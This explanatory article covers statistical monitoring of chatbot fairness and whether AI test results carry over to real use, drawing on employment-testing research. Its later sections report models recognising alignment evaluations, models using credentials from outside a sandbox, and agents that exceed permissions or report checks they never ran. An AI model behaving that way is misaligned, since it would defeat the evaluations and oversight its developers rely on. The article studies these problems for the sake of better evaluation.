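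A monitor should instead report both groups' rates of harmful answers and the difference between them, which here is 3,000 extra harmful answers per million answers to group B. How much this matters depends on the harm. A clumsy stereotype in a fairy tale is a much smaller problem than dangerous medical advice, so a monitor shouldn't add the two together.

The monitor also has to decide whether to compare answers to the same requests or to the requests each group makes. Suppose 2% of stories and 0.2% of other answers are harmful, regardless of who asks. If a sixth of group A's requests and a third of group B's are for stories, the overall rates of harmful answers will be 0.5% and 0.8%. A paired test would find no difference, because the chatbot treats both groups identically. Group B still gets harmful answers more often, and the developer could reduce the gap by making fewer stories harmful.

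### How many answers it takes to detect a rare harm

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates pA and pB at the usual 5% level, a monitor needs about

n = 7.85 × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

answers from each group. For 0.5% and 0.8%, that is 7.85 × 0.0129 / 0.000009, or about 11,300. Of these, roughly 56 answers in group A and 90 in group B would be harmful. The number changes a lot under other conditions:

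| Conditions | Answers needed from each group |
|---|---|
| The judge is always right and group membership is known | 11,300 |
| The judge misses 10% of harmful answers and flags 1% of acceptable ones | 34,200 |
| The monitor guesses each user's group and is right 80% of the time | 31,300 |
| Both groups get the same requests, and 0.4% of requests lead to harm in both | 4,400 |

In the second row, a small rate of false alarms means that about 69% of the answers the judge flags in group A would be harmless, and the ratio between the groups would appear to be 1.2 instead of 1.6. The problem is more serious if the judge is stricter with one group. If it wrongly flags 1.0% of acceptable answers to group A and 1.3% of those to group B, it will create a gap of 0.3 percentage points even when the answers to both groups are equally safe.

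The third row assumes two groups of equal size. Pymetrics lacked race data for most of its applicants, but a chatbot's operator may lack it for everyone and have to guess race from names. Wrong guesses mix the groups and shrink the measured gap between them.

Some requests cause trouble whatever the user's name is, and paired prompts cancel this out because both answers respond to the same request. Without pairing, checking each of OpenAI's 66 tasks separately for a gap like this one would take about 1.5 million answers, more than human raters could realistically grade.

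OpenAI already measures harms this rare when it compares models. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and graded the results automatically. It predicted that answers breaking the rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. It used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for checking several categories. Even at that level, detecting such a change 80% of the time would take about 185,000 conversations for each model. OpenAI could use the same method to compare groups by having one model rewrite each answer twice, with a different name for the user each time.

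Rates this low are also sensitive to how a company measures them. In March, OpenAI's estimate for GPT-5.4 Thinking implied that about 47 in 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. Its July estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 in 100,000. The company had changed its simulation between the two estimates, so the newer model may not be nearly that much better. Anyone comparing groups should grade both groups' answers at the same time and in the same way.

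### Auditing a narrow use

If a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank résumés, there are again applicants and decisions, so an auditor can calculate ordinary selection rates. The auditor can also submit the same résumé under different names, as researchers did when they sent fictional applications to large American companies.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) describes two such audits from 2024. Nghiem and colleagues asked models to choose the best candidates from lists of names for 40 occupations and found a preference for white men's names. An and colleagues found discrimination against Hispanic applicants, especially men. But *More Women, Same Stereotypes* warns that results from such tightly designed scenarios may not apply to other jobs or to real use.

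Newer results support that warning. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to choose names that were popular, associated with white people and older people, and less stereotypically male. Nghiem and colleagues found the opposite gender preference. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Bhetwal and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on the sentence.

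A model's answers can change a lot with a person's race or gender without consistently favouring one group. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' decisions with and without this information. GPT-4.1's answers moved by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale, enough to turn a 50% chance of yes into 98%. But that average ignores direction, so it would be just as large if the model favoured a group in half the cases and penalised it in the rest. A second analysis found that some groups got more favourable answers overall. An auditor should report both the size of the shifts and whether they consistently favour one group, because someone who loses a job to an arbitrary shift has also been treated badly.

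A company can avoid much of the problem of generalising by testing the exact model, instructions and job adverts that it uses. Detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 45% takes about 1,600 résumés per group, far fewer than looking for rare harms would take. A good result would show that the name alone has little effect in that use, but not that highly ranked applicants would be good workers, or that the model fairly treats résumés that mention a career break or a women's college.

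### Asking users what happened

An outcome survey comes closest to showing whether a chatbot leaves some groups worse off. About a week after a conversation, a developer could ask a random sample of users whether they had solved their problem, and invite them to give their race and gender. If 80% of one group and 75% of another had solved it, the developer would need about 1,100 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At a response rate of 10%, the developer would have to contact about 11,000 people per group.

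The people who reply may be unusually happy or unusually annoyed, and this could vary by group. A gap between groups also wouldn't prove the chatbot was at fault. People who ask for help with a job application face different employers, and some may face discrimination even after getting good advice. The Cleary test can compare people with the same score, but chatbot users don't have a score, so the developer would need to compare people with similar problems.

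To help find the cause, the developer could run an experiment that hides the names of a random half of the users who agree to take part from the model. If the gap between groups is smaller when the names are hidden, the model's response to names was part of the problem. The developer would need about 8,400 replies in all to detect that a five-point gap had disappeared completely, and the experiment still wouldn't show the effect of other clues to a user's group.

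The developer often can't collect outcomes itself, because another company has built a product on its model. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can prescribe one fair outcome for a system with so many uses, but that its provider and the organisations deploying it can each have specific duties. The provider could reasonably run large paired tests and publish the judge's error rates. A hospital that uses the model to answer patients' questions could then check whether patients in different groups understood the advice and got the care they needed.

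## Behaviour under test and behaviour at work

OpenAI's tests with invented names rely on a chatbot answering a researcher's prompt as it would answer a real user's. Employment researchers have good reason to doubt that people perform the same way when tested as they do at work. They distinguish typical performance, what someone does in everyday work, from maximum performance, what someone does when they know they are taking a test.

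### Supermarket cashiers

In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli measured supermarket cashiers' typical and maximum speed and accuracy. For typical performance, they took the average number of items each cashier scanned per shift and the number of entries the cashier cancelled. For maximum performance, they timed cashiers over several short periods. The results were only weakly related, so the timed sessions poorly predicted who worked fastest on an ordinary shift.

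Sackett and his co-authors attributed this to motivation. *Working Hard and Working Smart*, by Klehe and Anderson, describes the conditions that produce maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept instructions to do their best, and the task is short enough for them to keep concentrating. Almost everyone tries hard under those conditions, so the differences between people mostly reflect ability. On an ordinary shift, people also differ in how hard they try and how long they keep it up. A timed test can therefore identify cashiers who are able to work fast without showing which of them will work fast day to day.

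Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, later pooled the available studies and estimated a somewhat stronger correlation of 0.42. If both kinds of performance follow a bell curve, about 64% of the people in the top half at their best are also in the top half day to day, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Experiments broadly support the motivational explanation. Klehe and Anderson had 138 students spend an hour and a half looking up computer prices on two retailers' websites, with the quick-search function blocked to make the work tedious. Another eight students gave up early because they found it too boring or tiring. Students tried harder under maximum-performance conditions, and how well they did depended less on differences in effort and more on differences in knowledge and skill.

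*Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) found a similar pattern among 167 business students, whose classmates rated their teamwork. Ability and motivation both predicted typical teamwork, but only ability predicted teamwork during a five-day period of maximum performance. The motivation scores covered only 79 students, partly because an email fault and the attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted the interviews. An employer who tests applicants at their best and later rates their everyday work is measuring two different things. The paper cites the psychologist Robert Guion's suggestion that this mismatch partly explains why many hiring tests have low validity coefficients.

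Sackett himself concluded in 2007 that few studies had properly measured the relationship between typical and maximum performance. A fair comparison uses the same kind of task, measured in the same way and at the same time, but many studies compared, for example, a day of exercises at an assessment centre with months of ordinary work. Short tests also tend to give noisier scores, which lower the observed correlation. If the true correlation were 0.6 and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, researchers would observe only 0.38. The cashiers' typical and maximum speeds may therefore have been more closely related than they appeared.

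### Applicants who shade their answers

Job applicants can fake their answers on a personality test in a way that a cashier can't fake scanning speed, because anyone can tick "strongly agree" next to "I am always well organised". In 2006 a team led by Scott Birkeland pooled 33 studies that compared the personality test scores of job applicants and non-applicants. Applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion. Some of the gap could be real, since the two groups were different people, but applicants seem to exaggerate most on the traits that employers want.

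Psychologists disagree about whether this matters. Deniz Ones and two colleagues called it a red herring in 1996, because statistically removing people's tendency to give flattering answers left the tests' validity almost unchanged. Critics replied that the questionnaires used to measure this tendency are bad at detecting faking. In 2007 Joyce Hogan, Paul Barrett and Robert Hogan reported on 5,266 rejected applicants who took the same personality test again six months later. No more than 5.2% improved their scores on any scale, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. But people who had exaggerated the first time could have done so again, and the Hogans run a company that sells personality tests. The same year, six former journal editors agreed that employers probably can't prevent faking but disagreed about how much harm it does.

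Both sides may be right, because faking can change who gets hired without changing the validity coefficient much. Suppose a conscientiousness score correlates at 0.20 with job performance when everyone answers honestly. Then suppose a fifth of applicants, who are no better or worse at the job than the rest, raise their scores by one standard deviation by faking their answers. The correlation falls only to 0.19. But if the employer hires the top-scoring tenth, the fakers get 55% of the jobs. Each has a 28% chance of being hired, compared with 5.6% for an honest applicant.

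In this example, the average performance of the people hired falls only slightly, so the employer loses little, but honest applicants lose a lot. If everyone exaggerated equally, only a fixed pass mark would give wrong results, as with the military's faulty conversion table.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model doesn't get bored, so the explanation based on motivation doesn't directly apply. But a model can behave differently in a test if the prompt contains signs of testing and training has linked those signs to more careful behaviour.

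In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

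In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of a model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Institute reported this result in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

Suspicion alone doesn't make a test misleading. Let s be the share of test scenarios in which a model suspects a test, and s′ the share in real use. Let b be its rate of bad behaviour when it suspects a test, and b′ the rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then

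rate in real use − rate in tests = (s − s′)(b′ − b)

The gap is zero if the model behaves the same either way, or if it suspects a test equally often in real use. It is large only if suspicion is both more common in tests and linked to better behaviour. Here is an invented evaluation of 1,000 scenarios:

| | Scenarios | Bad behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model voices suspicion | 960 | 10 | 1.0% |
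| Model voices no suspicion | 40 | 4 | 10.0% |
| All scenarios | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |

If the model suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, the formula predicts a bad-behaviour rate of about 9.6% in real use, nearly seven times the test result.

The estimate is very uncertain, because four cases out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. A high rate of suspicion also makes a perfect result less reassuring, because fewer of the scenarios are useful. With no bad behaviour in 1,000 scenarios, an evaluator could normally be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%. If only 40 of those scenarios resembled real use in this respect, the limit would be about 7%.

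Comparing the two groups of scenarios doesn't prove that suspicion improved the behaviour, since scenarios that look like tests may differ in other ways. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, or mention the possibility without changing what it does. In the sandbox results, Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2 while voicing less suspicion, so suspicion is probably not the whole reason for the improvement since Mythos 5. But neither published figure shows how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it takes a situation to be real.

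### Psychological tests for language models

Questionnaires are even easier to recognise than staged scenarios. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks:

- For sexism, models rated statements such as "Women are too easily offended", then wrote reference letters for men and women. The researchers counted stereotyped words in the letters.
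- For racism, they answered questions about Black people's place in American society, then recommended neighbourhoods to people who said they were Black or white. The researchers compared how prosperous the neighbourhoods were.
- For morality, they rated the importance of values such as fairness and loyalty, then advised on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague.

The answers were only moderately consistent. Changing a colon to a question mark usually made little difference, but reversing the order of the answer options often changed the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items after the reversal.

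The tests correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Models with higher scores for valuing authority tended to score higher on "benevolent" sexism, the belief that women need men's protection (0.43), and those with higher scores for valuing fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). But with 17 models, a standard 95% interval for the correlation of 0.47 runs from about zero to 0.78, and many of the models came from the same families.

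Correlations between test scores and behaviour on the realistic tasks were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions on sensitive topics trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter doesn't. A developer who relied on the questionnaire could have mistaken one of the more biased models for one of the fairest and released it.

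The realistic tasks were imperfect criteria too. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the gap in neighbourhood recommendations rose steadily with size, from 0.86 for the smallest to 3.21 for the largest. A model without information about Chicago that picked at random would have a gap near zero, so the task partly measures knowledge of American cities. Larger models may have learned both which neighbourhoods are prosperous and which questionnaire answers are acceptable, which could by itself produce a negative correlation. The reference-letter measure is also flawed because its list of stereotypically female words includes "her", which any letter about a woman is likely to contain. These problems make the negative correlations hard to interpret, but the questionnaires still lack evidence that they predict anything a user would notice.

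Scenarios may work better than the statements in a personality questionnaire. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, adapted situational judgement tests, in which job applicants say what they would do in a realistic situation. They gave models detailed police-officer personas and collected about four million responses to police scenarios. The results were stable across repeated runs and predicted scores on benchmarks of truthfulness and emotional understanding better than a conventional personality questionnaire did. But most of the results come from one small model, and predicting another benchmark is easier than predicting behaviour in deployment.

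### Whether agents have stable traits

A different approach is to ignore what models say about themselves and record what they do. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 records of AI agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task. They measured 318 features of each record, such as how often an agent stated a plan or used words like "never". They adjusted for the task and the harness, then asked three questions about each feature:

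1. Does it give similar results when the records for one model on one task are split in half? 179 features passed.
2. Do differences between models on one task also appear on others? 118 of those passed.
3. Does it distinguish between models? 79 of those passed.

The 79 features grouped into six traits, including how much an agent plans and how energetic it sounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most planful models and GPT-5.1 among the least. More planful models tended to complete more tasks, with a correlation of 0.38. Self-reported personality barely predicted the six traits. The average correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.11, whereas people's self-reports typically correlate at about 0.30 with matching behaviour. Some of this weakness may come from how Zhao and colleagues matched self-reports to traits. They paired extraversion with a trait that depends on phrases such as "let me check",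 which may be little more than a writing habit.

Agents have some habits that persist across tasks, but the standard for persistence was low, since a feature could pass the second check with an average correlation of 0.3 between tasks. At that level, averaging the feature over two tasks would give a reliability of 0.46, and averaging over 12 would give 0.84. Someone who wants to know how an agent usually works should therefore watch it on many kinds of task.

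The records that Zhao and colleagues describe as coming from the wild all come from 21 public benchmarks. The study shows that some behaviour carries over from one test to another, but it does not establish whether behaviour carries over to ordinary use. The traits also mostly concern style, such as an agent's tendency to plan, which is little help in predicting whether it will stay within its permissions.

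### Watching real work

Employers deal with the gap between typical and maximum performance by using records that workers barely notice, observing them for longer, and hiring on probation. Each method has a rough counterpart for AI.

The closest equivalent to the supermarket's scanning records is a sample of real conversations. These contain the requests users make in practice, and the model has no test to recognise. To protect privacy, a developer can remove names, limit who sees the text, or have an LLM judge read it instead of people, as OpenAI did in its study of names. But if nobody may read the conversations, nobody can check the judge for mistakes. Letting users opt out is fair to them, but it may remove many of the most sensitive conversations, where errors can do the most harm.

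Real use also rarely comes with a known right answer. A till can count items, but no record shows whether someone should have taken a chatbot's advice to leave their job, and users may give higher ratings to answers that flatter them. Monitoring is easier for actions that leave a trace. A log can show whether an agent opened a file without permission or reported running a check it never ran.

Realistic tests keep the known answers and try to remove the signs of a test. One way is to have the new model reply to messages from past conversations, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. This works for a single reply, but the user's later messages responded to the old model's answer, so they no longer fit. Testing an agent that sends emails or changes files requires a convincing copy of the systems around it, which is expensive to build.

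A developer can check how realistic its tests are by comparing how often a model's outputs express suspicion of being tested, in tests and in real use. If the rates are 96% and 2%, the tests are a poor match for real use, even if they look lifelike to their writers. Similar rates would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. The comparison would also lose its value if developers trained models to stop mentioning tests.

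### Staged release as probation

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users and expands access if the results are good. This resembles hiring someone on probation, which the 1978 guidelines count as a test. Probation lasts longer than an interview and involves the real job, but the worker still knows it is a test. In 2005, Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn found that new employees at a large Italian bank took more days off once their twelve-week probation ended and they became harder to dismiss.

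Staged release may be better than probation in this respect, since a model that gets ordinary requests and instructions has little evidence that the release is limited. For the early stages, a random share of users is better than volunteers, who tend to be enthusiasts and know how to work around a model's faults. Even a random sample can't show what happens after millions of people have learned what the model can do, or reveal a harm that takes a year to develop. Longer observation would help, but developers often replace a model within months.

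Rare events are even harder to detect. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in a million conversations. A first stage of one million conversations has a 63% chance of including at least one case, and the developer needs three million to raise that to 95%. If the automatic check catches only half of the cases, the developer needs six million conversations for a 95% chance of catching one. If the check also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, reviewers must sort through about 6,000 false alarms in those six million to find roughly three real cases.

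A test can create a rare situation as often as needed, but the model may recognise that it is being tested. Observing real use avoids that problem, but the situation may not arise until the model has millions of users. A developer can partly assess whether test results carry over to real use by measuring some common, checkable behaviour in both, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions on similar tasks. If the rates differ widely, there is little reason to trust the test results for rare and serious behaviour. If the rates are similar, those results are more believable, although a model that behaves consistently when little is at stake could still behave differently when the stakes are high.
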